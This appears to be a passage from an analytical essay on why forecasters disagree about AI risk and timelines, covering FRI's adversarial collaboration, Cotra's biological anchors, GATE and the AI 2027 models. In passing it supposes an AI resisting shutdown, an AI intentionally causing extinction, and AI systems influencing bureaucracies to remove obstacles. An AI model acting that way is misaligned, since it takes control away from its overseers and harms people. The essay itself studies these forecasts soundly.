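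The table also doesn't show a split within the concerned group, whose median estimate stays at 25% in the row on self-sustaining AI. Some would be more worried by the finding because dangerous abilities had arrived sooner than they expected, and others would be less worried because evaluators had been competent enough to catch them in time. Nearly all the sceptics would be more worried, and their median estimate would rise tenfold to 1%, but they gave the finding only a 1% chance. Most of the expected convergence comes from the likelier case, in which there is no such finding by 2030 and the concerned group becomes slightly less worried. Both sides move in the same direction, one further than the other, whereas people often picture a good crux as one on which the two sides meet in the middle.

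The question that would do second most to bring the groups together was whether the computing power needed for the best results in some major field of AI would fall a hundredfold within one month. Participants saw such a drop as a sign that AI had learned to improve itself, which almost everyone would find alarming. The concerned group put the probability of the drop at about 15%, and the sceptics put it at 2%.

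Some of the most debated topics turned out to be useless as cruxes. The median person in both groups would not change their estimate if American economic growth averaged 4% a year to 2030, if AI wrote hit apps and journal articles on its own, or if the US government required developers to test AI systems before release. Economic evidence may not settle the dispute because people disagree about what it implies. FRI asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The concerned gave this 43% and the sceptics 2%, with no overlap between the two groups' estimates. But ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no connection. Some reasoned that AI capable of producing that much growth must be powerful enough to be dangerous, while others reasoned that people must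 have learned to control it. Yudkowsky had made a similar inference in 2021 when he counted rapid growth before the end as evidence for Christiano's picture of the future.

Rosenberg and colleagues offer several reasons why events by 2030 explain so little. Seventy years remain between 2030 and 2100, and there may be better questions that nobody thought of. Arithmetic also limits how much the sceptics can expect to move. Someone at 0.1% can't coherently think there is more than a 10% chance of learning something that would raise their estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

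The last reason they give, which they credit to Alex Lawsen, is the most relevant to whether people can use each other's models. When asked what they would conclude if an AI resisted being shut down, someone who expects dangerous AI may picture a system that defies powerful governments, while a sceptic may picture a trivial case that only technically fits the wording. They then seem to react differently to the same event, but they have imagined different events and might react the same way to either.

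### A thousand years

The third explanation was that the groups differ about the longer term. Both expected "powerful AI", defined as AI that outperforms human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. When FRI asked in what year, if ever, AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median answers were 2045 for the concerned and 2450 for the sceptics, three of whom answered "never".

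The sceptics therefore accept most of the predictions about the technology but expect centuries to pass before AI takes over. In follow-up interviews and written comments, they explained that even AI that could do 95% of mental work would leave a long tail of important tasks to humans, as has happened with self-driving cars. They thought machines would need physical skills to control resources, and would acquire them much later than mental ones. They also gave a 20% chance that people would build powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, because of cost or a collective decision. The concerned group put this at 4%. Narayanan makes a similar argument about leftover tasks, and someone who had learned his model could probably have predicted much of what the sceptics said.

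At one participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period. These included extinction by any route involving AI, the loss of half the human population, and average well-being falling below 4 out of 10.

| Chance of at least one such outcome | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
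| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

(The rows don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median.)

The study's most surprising result is that people whose estimates of the chance of catastrophe this century differ by a factor of more than 150 nearly agree about whether AI will eventually go badly wrong. Many of the sceptics didn't consider themselves relaxed about AI, and one wrote that a 1% risk was a high risk.

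The groups agree less than they appear to in the bottom row, because FRI changed both the outcomes and the time horizon. Widening the outcomes while keeping the 2100 horizon reduces the ratio between the groups' forecasts from about 170 to under 5, and extending the horizon then reduces it to 1.3. In percentage points, however, widening the outcomes increases the gap from 20 to 27, and only the longer horizon reduces it, to 10. Which change did more to bring the groups together therefore depends on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. The groups also still differ on which disasters are more likely. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that an AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, against the median sceptic's 0.02%. The sceptics were more worried about a large drop in well-being caused by people misusing AI, at 4% against 2%.

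Forecasters also have not shown that they can predict events a thousand years ahead. Most evidence about their accuracy concerns political events within two years. It may be easier to agree on 30% or 40% when the question is so remote that people choose a moderate number because they don't know.

### Default success and default failure

The fourth explanation was that the disagreement starts from outlooks that have little to do with AI. Teshi, one of the concerned, described sceptics as reasoning by "default success" and the concerned as reasoning by "default failure". Sceptics multiply the probabilities of the several events that extinction would require and get a small number. The concerned do the same for the events that survival would require, and also get a small number.

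A made-up case shows how much this choice can matter. If extinction requires five independent steps, each with a 30% chance, the risk is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If survival requires five independent things to go right, each with an 80% chance, humanity survives with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and the risk is about 67%. None of the individual estimates is extreme. Raising one step from 30% to 40% would hardly affect the gap, because most of it comes from which outcome each side thinks needs explaining. The disagreement is structural, even though both sides express it in probabilities.

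The two groups also used different reference classes. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group started from the extinctions of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. The sceptics thought it extraordinary that a species hundreds of thousands of years old should die out this century, while the concerned group thought it extraordinary that the species should survive alongside something much smarter.

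They also disagreed about how far to trust a long argument. The concerned group gave weight to the theory of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to adopt the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources. Sceptics thought the theory showed that dangerous behaviour was possible, but not that it was likely. Blake told Wesley, a member of the concerned group, that when theory meets reality, "reality usually overwhelms theory". Wesley thought reference classes were less useful here than in most forecasts, so he argued about AI directly.

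Because the gap persisted, Rosenberg and colleagues infer that the dispute goes beyond facts about AI. This is plausible but not very secure. As they acknowledge, participants got little new evidence in two months of discussion, and people who disagreed only about unobserved facts would also have kept their views. The researchers based their account of the two outlooks on their reading of forum posts, calls and surveys, and did not measure the outlooks separately. They don't know why people hold these outlooks, though they mention training, personality and social incentives as possible influences.

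### How far to trust the numbers

The sample was small, with only eleven people on each side. The researchers report that only a handful of cruxes stay near the top of the rankings once they allow for chance. Results also vary widely between pairs, which the medians don't show. The question about self-sustaining AI removes 5% of the disagreement between Blake and Yael but 23% of that between Flint and Riley, and it increases disagreement for a few pairs.

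FRI selected participants because they disagreed. The sceptics had already spent four months in a tournament with people more worried than they were and still put the risk below 1%, so they were unusually unlikely to change their minds. Selecting such people helps to identify what divides committed opponents, but the results are weaker evidence of how an undecided person would respond to the same arguments. Open Philanthropy's role is another complication, because it paid for the study and recommended many of the concerned participants, and under the rules a panel of its researchers would decide whether AI had caused a catastrophe.

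Conditional forecasts are also shaky evidence. Few studies have checked whether people make them well, and the forecasters got no feedback on theirs. When the concerned spent ten minutes on whether AI would kill people in two separate and escalating incidents by 2030, they said such incidents would raise their median estimate of catastrophe to 37%. When they spent an hour on a version of the same question, the figure was 17%, below their original estimate. One of them said 90% and another 6%. Perhaps some were thinking about the dangerous AI behind the incidents and others about the public reaction. The instructions did not specify whether to consider the event alone or everything it would imply about the world, and the researchers believe most people considered the wider implications.

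People also didn't always react as they said they would. The concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies would change their estimates little, yet several lowered their estimates during the study because of political attention to AI. The group's median fell by five points in two months, several times as much as the best crux is expected to narrow the gap by 2030. If people are this bad at predicting their own updates, a measure built on those predictions may miss the questions that will matter.

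The wording of the most important question also caused trouble. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement couldn't tell how hard one of its tests of AI autonomy was meant to be. The test seemed fairly easy on one reading, but on another it would take a team of human engineers. Rosenberg and colleagues accept that better wording would reduce such problems but not eliminate them, and they invited readers to propose stronger cruxes. They also wonder whether a smaller group would get further if its members got on particularly well, met in person and had research assistants.

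Scholars in other fields have had somewhat more success with adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) draws on a survey of 29 scholars from 13 such projects, in which about 34% said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. These figures probably overstate the method's success, since the sample includes only people who finished their projects. Some of those scholars could also run a study together and learn when each side's intuition held, whereas the participants in FRI's project could not run an experiment to test their views about the year 2100.

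Most of their questions resolve in 2030, so it is too early to score either group on the main cruxes. One forecast from the 2022 tournament has already resolved. The superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030, but it happened in July 2025. The experts were more accurate about how fast AI was moving, but the 2023 study suggests this should change few minds about the danger. One of the quick questions was about AI solving novel mathematical problems. If it did, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk would go from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant would be slightly *less* worried than if it did not.

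## Numerical models that others can adjust

Participants in FRI's study exchanged probabilities and did not have to publish any calculation behind them, but some forecasters publish theirs as a spreadsheet or simulator. A rival can enter different numbers and see the resulting date, which seems like an easy way to operate someone else's model.

### Biological anchors

The best-known early example is the report on biological anchors that Cotra wrote at Open Philanthropy in 2020. She wanted to forecast transformative AI, by which she meant AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. For each year *t*, her model compares *A*(*t*), the most computing power that anyone could afford for training a single AI system, with *R*(*t*), the computing power needed to train a transformative one. The probability of transformative AI by that year is then

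P[*R*(*t*) ≤ *A*(*t*)].

*A* rises as companies spend more and chips get cheaper, and *R* falls as researchers find better algorithms. Cotra estimated the starting value of *R* from biological anchors, including the computation a brain performs while a person grows up and the computation evolution performed in producing brains. She gave most weight to the computation needed to train an artificial network about as large as a brain. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reviews earlier forecasts of this kind and gives her median date as 2050.

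Training AI systems costs far more if they must learn mostly from tasks with slow feedback. Someone balancing a broom on one hand finds out in under a second whether they did well, while someone running a company may wait months or years.

Kokotajlo disagreed with Cotra about that input and kept the rest. In 2020 he had considered about half a dozen ways to forecast AI, including surveys of scientists and one of Hanson's methods, and concluded that Cotra's was the best starting point. In Habryka's *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from November 2023, he described her middle case as many trillions of training examples, each containing ten thousand to a million seconds of experience. He thought AI could learn mostly from short examples, with a few long ones added at the end. His figures were 100 trillion examples of predicting the next moment and 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds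 each. If a moment lasts about a second, each part comes to 10¹⁴ seconds, so the long tasks only double the total. Making all 100 trillion examples as long as those in Cotra's middle case would multiply the total by thousands at least.

In the same dialogue he spoke of a gap of four factors of ten in training computation as equivalent to about ten years. At that rate, cutting *R* a thousandfold brings the date forward by about seven and a half years. This disagreement is purely about a parameter. Kokotajlo could operate Cotra's model, and both could see which number they disagreed on.

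Yudkowsky objected to comparing *R* with *A* at all. In a December 2021 essay, he pointed out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect AI to arrive once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use power differently, so a brain's power use is a poor guide to a computer's, and he thought the same was true of computation. How much computation an AI needs depends on what its designers know. He expected them to succeed by a method nobody could yet describe, so he didn't believe forecasters could estimate *R* from the brain and then reduce it a little each year. He couldn't have expressed this objection by changing the numbers in Cotra's spreadsheet.

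Karnofsky replied that he valued the model mainly as a rough bound on the date, and didn't rely on it to predict how people would build transformative AI. He thought that once training on the scale of a brain became affordable, something like existing methods would probably be enough, and that an unforeseen method would be more likely to bring the date forward. This is a good answer to someone who says the estimate is too precise, but a weaker one for anyone who suspects that existing methods lack something more computation can't supply.

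The upper bound is also harder to establish than it looks. Ege Erdil, a researcher then at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, had thought the computation performed by evolution was a solid bound. He later realised that people can only observe a planet where evolution did produce intelligence, so ours may have been unusually lucky, and evolution may typically need much more computation. He worked through the correction and found that it didn't matter, but he took having missed it at first as a reason to trust such arguments less.

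Forecasters also disagree about the method's record. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain and predicted human-level AI by about 2010. Yudkowsky treated this as a failure of the method. Cotra said in 2023 that Moravec was looking "super good", because he had seen that AI would become interesting once computers were big enough. Erdil replied that if AI arrived around 2037, Cotra's own median, Moravec's predicted wait of 22 years would have been too short by more than a factor of two.

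### Three forecasters and one question

The 2023 dialogue is the best record of people arguing with such a model in front of them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, brought Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil together for three hours. He asked them when AI could replace 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed at the time. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

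Cotra and Kokotajlo soon decided that their disagreement was one of degree. Both pictured agents built from language models with a lot of tinkering, but Cotra thought the tinkering would take longer, partly because language models were still poor at learning new things from a few examples and at coping with strange or hostile inputs. She also thought useful products had appeared about two years later than she had expected. Kokotajlo admitted the same mistake, but he thought AI companies could use unpolished systems internally long before the public could, and that AI would help with the polishing.

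The structure of the model magnified this modest difference. In 2023, companies could still make much larger AI systems just by spending more on chips they could already buy. After a few years of this, they would need new chip factories and data centres, and growth would slow down. Someone who thinks the required computing power lies just below that point gets an early date, and someone who thinks it lies just above gets a much later one. Cotra put the chance of the milestone within three or four years, before the easy growth ran out, at about 25%. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not. Cotra remarked that 25% and 50% differ by one bit of evidence, and that it is hard to argue about a single bit. (In odds the difference is a factor of three, or about 1.6 bits.)

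They also disagreed about how to allow for delays. Cotra and Erdil thought a forecaster should multiply the wait by some factor, because big projects usually take longer than people expect. Kokotajlo would instead add about three years. He argued that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but that nobody halves the slope of a long-running trend for that reason. He said he had already doubled his estimate for the fastest scenarios, since he could easily picture the milestone arriving in 2025.

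Erdil disagreed in a different way. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy had extended Cotra's model to include AI speeding up AI research, and Erdil had experimented with Davidson's version and worked on newer ones. He said he would agree with Cotra if he fully trusted Davidson's model. But he gave only a 50% chance that he would think in 30 years that it had captured most of what mattered. If it hadn't, he saw no other clear route to the milestone and expected a very long wait.

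Suppose, for illustration, that the model gives the milestone an 85% chance within 40 years. If Erdil thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is wrong, he must give the milestone only a 15% chance in that case for his overall forecast to be 50%, since 0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 15% = 50%. He and Cotra could use the same settings and still be 27 years apart, because he doubts the whole calculation, and no setting in it expresses that doubt.

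Kokotajlo had started by saying that he didn't understand Erdil's views very well. The most useful exchange came when Cotra asked what would change Erdil's mind. Erdil expected AI to stay bad at carrying skills into unfamiliar areas, so he said he would move substantially towards Cotra's view if, in 2025, he saw an AI trained on other kinds of video game become decent at its first shooting game within about an hour of play. Habryka guessed that Cotra would expect this ability within a decade and was surprised that she leaned towards no. She thought AI could transform research without it, just as a grizzly bear can catch salmon without being generally clever.

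Near the end, Kokotajlo wrote a short scenario and asked everyone how likely they would consider artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 if each stage came true.

| Stage of the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it begins | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. A better model can use a screen, keyboard and mouse (early 2024) | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. It becomes a popular general assistant (third quarter of 2024) | 65% | 37% | 12% |
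| 3. A bigger model plays some games decently at the first try (early 2025) | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Agents roughly double researchers' productivity at AI companies (third quarter of 2025) | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. AI does basically all the research at one company (early 2026) | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6. Superintelligence (third quarter of 2026) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Erdil's large jump at stage 5 surprised Cotra. She reasoned that someone who expected decades of progress should still expect a long way to go after AI had automated research, since an AI that is good at research may be bad at other things. Erdil explained that he had imagined an AI that could run the entire company. If it could do only the research, he said, he might move up slightly or not at all. Cotra had worked out what answer his model implied, and so discovered that he had answered a different question. A table of numbers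 alone would have hidden the misreading, and Erdil would have seemed to agree with Kokotajlo at stage 5.

### Where the three moved

By early 2025, all three had posted updates in the comments. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that his timeline was about the geometric mean of Cotra's and Kokotajlo's 2023 timelines, or roughly seven years. Cotra said she was now close to him. She had funded a set of tests of AI agents and expected agents to master them in two to three years, but they were on course to do it in half that time. She still had no assistant that could book her flights, though, and said that if she had seen both the faster progress and such an assistant, she would have shared Kokotajlo's timeline.

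She then asked Kokotajlo whether superintelligence by 2027 would require useful personal assistants in 2024. She said that many people strongly believe weaker products must come first, that he hardly believed it, and that she was somewhere in between. He answered that he expected such assistants only a year or two before superintelligence. Her question was about how events are connected, and she found it only after the evidence from benchmarks had conflicted with the evidence from products.

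Erdil shortened his forecast from 40 years to 30. He had expected AI companies to need about ten years to reach $30 billion a year in revenue, but the revenue trend pointed to 2026. He had also suggested that AI might win olympiad gold in five years, and it did so in under two. He didn't divide his whole forecast by two or three because he thought that progress at keeping track of long tasks was about what he had expected. Kokotajlo kept his median at 2027 at the time, then moved it to a later date over the course of 2025.

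Kokotajlo has since judged that the world reached roughly stage 4 of his scenario, a few months late. His 2023 answers implied that this would make him about 90% confident of AGI by 2027, yet in November 2025 his median was 2030. The delay explains some of the difference, and participants had complained from the start that the stages were too vague to judge. But FRI's participants also didn't react as they had said they would, so it isn't safe to treat such answers as part of a person's model.

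Kokotajlo and Erdil found one clear test, which Kokotajlo describes in the comments on *AI Timelines*. He is a philosopher who has many ideas for AI experiments but doesn't write code. He expected that within four years AI assistants would probably be able to build most of these experiments in place of human engineers. Erdil thought this probably wouldn't happen within fifteen. By Kokotajlo's account, whoever is wrong after four years will move towards the other's view, so the test can be judged in late 2027.

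### An economy with controls

Epoch AI helped put Davidson's model online in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, which has a playground where visitors can enter their own parameters and watch the graphs change. The model divides research on AI software and chips into many tasks. Users set how much computing power is needed to automate all of them and how much less is needed to automate the first 20%. With Davidson's settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project, the model with the same structure but newer data predicts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, because progress in both computing and algorithms has been faster than Davidson expected.

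Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the whole economy in three linked parts. In the first, investment buys *effective compute*, computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. In the second, effective compute determines what share of work tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available. In the third, automation raises output, part of which goes into more computing power and research, and the cycle repeats. A single imaginary planner chooses all the investments to maximize the total value of people's consumption, counting future consumption for less.

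Within this structure, the user can change the computing power needed for full automation, the returns to research on chips and software, the physical limits on chips, and how costly it is to expand production quickly. She can also cap the size of training runs to imitate regulation, and compare several runs of the model side by side. One control sets how much more computing power is needed to automate the last tasks than the first, which is close to the question at issue in the 2021 dispute over takeoff. In the model, AI takes over most tasks soon after a threshold if this gap is small, and gradually if it is large. *AI Futures Model* reports that the model gives AGI in 2034 with the median settings.

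*GATE* explains at length that users can't adjust several of the assumptions people argue about most. The model leaves out the effect of AI on research in other fields, which could make it too conservative. The researchers omitted this effect partly because it often leads to growth without limit, which their method of solving the model can't handle. A person who expects explosive growth will therefore find one of its main causes missing. The list of human tasks is also fixed, so a person who thinks new jobs will replace automated ones can't enter that belief. The model omits the cost of gathering data, even though the researchers think this could matter most for tasks that AI must learn in the physical world. It also represents all the companies competing to build AI as a single planner.

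Users can switch on an uncertainty option, under which the planner doesn't know how much automation a given amount of computing power will bring and learns from what happens. Even then, every possibility the planner considers is a curve relating computing power to automated tasks. In 2023, Erdil doubted whether any such curve was the right thing to draw.

### The AI 2027 models and titotal's critique

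"AI 2027" starts from a different measurement, METR's estimates of the *time horizon* of AI systems. This is the length of the tasks they can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the tasks take people. The simpler of its two timelines models extends METR's trend to the estimated horizon needed for a *superhuman coder*, an AI that does a company's programming as well as its best engineer, much faster and in many copies. A separate takeoff model covers the steps from there to superintelligence. It estimates how long human researchers would need for each step, then shortens that time according to how much AI would speed up the research.

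In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the code, which he found fairly simple at about 300 lines. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) objected to the structure more than to the settings. Much of his criticism concerned an option in which the time horizon grows faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The forecasters included it because they reasoned that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, so the horizon must at some point become infinite.

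The table shows, for illustration, how long the trend takes to reach the target if the first doubling takes four months.

| Doublings needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 months | 26 months |
| 15 | 60 months | 32 months |
| 20 | 80 months | 35 months |
| Any number | no limit | under 40 months |

With steady doubling, the forecast date depends heavily on how good AI is today and how good it has to become. With the accelerating curve, these inputs hardly matter, because any target is reached within 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months. A user who doubts the forecast and sets a much harder target will see the date move by only a few months, and may conclude that the forecast is robust.

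People can turn this option off, and at least one did. *The practical value of flawed models* describes how its writer looked quickly at the code, found the accelerating curve suspicious, and set its probability to about zero. The writer still missed how strange the curve was, as well as several of the other problems that titotal later found. Finding those problems required reading every line and asking why it was there, whereas changing the probability took only one edit.

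Lifland checked the critique for errors before titotal published it, and had already released an updated model in early June. titotal thought the update addressed some of his objections but left most of them unresolved. In reply, Lifland called the model the "least bad" one available. He said he would rather publish a flawed calculation than keep it private, because publishing lets others see where a forecast comes from and improve on it. titotal's critique supports this argument, since it depended on having a calculation to examine rather than a hunch.

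titotal wanted more than that. In his field, people expect a model to have a strong theoretical justification, or to match existing data, before anyone relies on its predictions, and he worried about readers who were making life decisions on the basis of this one. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* finds that many of the disagreements come down to how closely each calculation should match past data, and thinks that titotal sometimes demands too much. Neither standard is unreasonable. A physicist can refuse to use an unvalidated model and wait, but a person choosing a career this year will act on some forecast, and an informal one may be no better. The two sides accept different evidence, which makes this a dispute between frameworks even though they conducted it largely through code.

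### Rebuilding the model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new model that combined timelines and takeoff. The model has three stages. In the first, AI automates coding, at a date that still depends on METR's trend. In the second, AI becomes as good as the best human researchers at *research taste*, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. In the third, AI improves itself without human help.

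With Lifland's median settings, the superhuman coder arrives in December 2031. The old model gave January 2027 with the accelerating curve and September 2028 with the steady one. The AI Futures Project attributes about one year of the five-year delay from the earlier date to new parameter values and another to slower projected growth in computing power and staff. Roughly two years come from giving early AI systems less effect on research, partly because the old timelines model had left out diminishing returns. It implied that if AI made researchers twice as fast, software would improve twice as fast for ever, because it made no allowance for ideas becoming harder to find. The forecasters hadn't noticed this assumption. The last year comes from recognising that research requires both labour and computing power for experiments. Most of the five years therefore came from changes that users could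 not have made with the old model's sliders, and the forecasters say that better modelling changed their views more than new evidence did.

Takeoff in the new model depends heavily on a ratio *b*, the time that one doubling of AI's contribution to research takes divided by the time the previous doubling took. Christiano's schedule from 2021, in which the doublings took 12, 6 and 3 months, has *b* = 0.5. In the older takeoff model, *b* was about 0.7. At that value, if the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings take about 19 months, and even an unlimited number would take only 20. The new model's median is about 1.2, counting only improvements in research taste. With the same six-month first doubling, ten doublings would then take 13 years. The simulations run faster than this because they also include better coding and more computing power. In 38% of the simulations *b* is below 1,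 so each doubling is quicker than the last.

Putting takeoff in these terms is progress, because three forecasts from different years fit on one scale and people can argue about the value of *b*. But the forecasters estimated *b* from the gap in research taste between top and median researchers, how fast AI acquires taste, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. Someone who doesn't think of research taste as a quantity that AI steadily acquires wouldn't know what values to enter.

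| | GATE | AI 2027 models | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence for the date | Computing power needed to automate all tasks | METR's time horizons | METR's time horizons |
| What feeds back into AI progress | Economic output, through investment | AI speeding up software research | AI coding and research taste |
| What a user can change | Costs, returns to research, ease of substitution, some policies | Any number in the code, including the chance of the accelerating curve | The shape of the trend, AI's effect on research, limits on experiments |
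| What a user can't change without rebuilding it | One planner, fixed tasks, no AI effect on research in other fields | Labour as the only input to software progress | No automation of chip research or the wider economy |

The forecasters compare their model's results with their own judgment. Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of data. He also raised the chance that AI would go from automating coding to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the rest of the economy. Kokotajlo intuitively expected AI to automate coding sooner than the model predicted, but decided that his intuition was probably wrong. A visitor who copies either man's settings gets the model's output, which may differ from that man's forecast by a year and a half.

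Visitors also treat the default settings as the official view. After journalists misunderstood how the team's forecasts had changed, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). They also replaced Lifland's settings with Kokotajlo's as the website's default to reduce the confusion.

### Same inputs, different structure

Much can depend on an assumption with no number attached. Suppose, for example, that AI does 90% of research work 100 times faster, and people do the other 10% at their old speed.

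If every project needs both kinds of work, the human part is a bottleneck. A project that used to take ten hours still needs one hour of human work, and the other nine hours shrink to 5.4 minutes. The speed-up is

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/100) ≈ 9.2.

If the tasks are perfect substitutes, a laboratory can simply do more of whatever AI does well. Nine-tenths of its effort produces 100 times as much as before, and the total rises by a factor of

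0.1 + 0.9 × 100 = 90.1.

Both calculations use the same inputs, but they also differ in which evidence matters. If AI becomes 1,000 times faster at its share of the work, the first answer rises only from 9.2 to 9.9, while the second rises to about 900. If AI instead learns half of the remaining human work, so that people do 5%, the first answer nearly doubles to 16.8, while the second barely changes. A forecaster using the first structure will watch for the tasks that AI still can't do, while one using the second will watch how fast and cheap AI is getting, and each may not understand why the other finds a piece of news important.

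Kokotajlo and Cotra had briefly discussed this in 2023. Kokotajlo thought that OpenAI could do research about ten times faster if it had AI engineers. Cotra answered that a tenfold speed-up is a lot. If the work left to humans is a bottleneck, a speed-up that large requires AI to take over at least 90% of the work, even if AI does its part instantly.

A modeller can sometimes turn this structural choice into a parameter. Economists often combine tasks with a formula containing a number *ρ*, which sets how easily one task can replace another. In the example, output rises by a factor of

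(0.1 + 0.9 × 100^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*).

Setting *ρ* = 1 gives 90.1, and *ρ* = −1 gives 9.2. Epoch's researchers included such a parameter in *GATE*, so people who disagree about bottlenecks can move one slider and see the effect. But *ρ* stays constant over time, and the researchers acknowledge that the real relationship between human and AI work is likely to be more complex and to change.

Published models generally seem to let people exchange forecasts about any quantity the builders included, which is very useful. This established what Kokotajlo and Cotra disagreed about and let Erdil say exactly how far he trusted them both. But the controls can't show users which quantities are missing, and a long row of sliders makes it easy to believe that none are. In a comment thread about the "AI 2027" takeoff forecast, Lifland denied that the model assumed an intelligence explosion, since users could enter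 their own guesses and get less than a 50% chance of one. But he sympathised with critics who rejected the framework and not only its settings, because he felt somewhat the same about other people's work, particularly Epoch's GATE. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that disputes over how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about the parameters.

A sceptic can also get a misleading answer from a model that runs without errors. Suppose she believes, as Narayanan does, that people will keep finding new work around whatever AI automates. In GATE, she can only approximate this view by making full automation require an enormous amount of computing power. The program will then return a late date, perhaps 2070, at which AI does everything. She expects the list of tasks to have changed by then, so she doesn't forecast any such date, but anyone who saw the result would mistake it for her forecast.

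## "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology", 2025–2026

"AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" appeared two weeks apart in April 2025, by coincidence, and readers soon treated them as the fast and slow ends of one scale. Their authors have since debated each other on podcasts, answered each other in print and written an essay together. They have also made predictions specific enough to compare with the events of 2026.

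### Two causal accounts

"AI 2027" starts inside the AI companies. Scott Alexander, writing for the AI Futures Project in 2025, said the team expected AI to begin improving itself within 2 to 10 years. He sees nothing to stop AI companies from using each new model to build the next, because they face little regulation and are very good at using AI. The resulting systems would then deal with obstacles elsewhere, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. In this scenario, only the AI companies, the government and the military need to adopt AI early, and slower adoption by everyone else would not change the outcome much.

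Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, hold that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and that a long causal chain lies between a new capability and its effects on society. In slides for a talk on their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan divides the chain into four stages. Researchers develop methods, such as language models, and companies turn these into products, such as a code editor. Individuals then learn to use the products, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limits. In the last, institutions can get stuck for decades, as American air traffic control has with its mid-twentieth-century technology.

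The accounts differ most over whether better AI can shorten the later stages. The "AI 2027" team thinks a capable enough system could shorten all of them, but Narayanan and Kapoor disagree. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, subtitled "What if AGI Can't Be Developed in an Ivory Tower?", is an outsider's attempt to find the assumptions behind the slow account.

### A worldview as a bundle

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a worldview as a tight bundle of assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence, epistemic tools, predictions and possibly values. Because these parts reinforce one another, two contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. Narayanan and Kapoor report that many readers found the thesis of "AI as Normal Technology" so obvious that it hardly needed stating.

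The word "normal" caused confusion straight away. One commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* said it made them think of smartphones, apps and autocorrect, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity as normal. They now think "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but they wanted one that openly opposed treating AI as an exception.

Evidence about doctors' use of AI shows how differently the two sides read the present. Alexander, a doctor, cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says the figure feels right. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but for purposes that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The surveys used different questions,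 which may explain much of the gap, but the two sides are also interested in different things. Alexander thinks the most aggressive adopters set the pace, so he looks for professionals who use AI without waiting for their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how often people use it and for what. They observe that each side seems to grow more certain as evidence accumulates, which is discouraging because the dispute is about things people can already measure.

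The two sides also reason about risk differently. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can put a meaningful probability on an AI catastrophe, because there is no useful reference class or precise model of how it would happen. Alexander replies that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war, and that policymakers still have to weigh it. He compares the dispute to early March 2020, when some people extrapolated the spread of COVID-19 and others thought that predicting a global pandemic required too many unproven assumptions. The example shows that a risk can be serious before anyone can estimate it well. One case can't establish how often such warnings come true, though, and Alexander concedes that a critic could cite scares that came to nothing.

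At least one other critic made many of Alexander's objections without having read them. This critic, who wrote *AI is not normal technology*, says in the comments that they found Alexander's essay only after posting their own, and acknowledges "tons of overlap". Such overlap is to be expected if the objections come more from a shared worldview than from anything peculiar to Alexander.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that mixing the two accounts risks an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They add that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong wholesale. They have a point, because someone who takes rapid self-improvement from "AI 2027" and slow adoption from "AI as Normal Technology" has to explain why an AI that outperforms every researcher can't help people adopt it faster.

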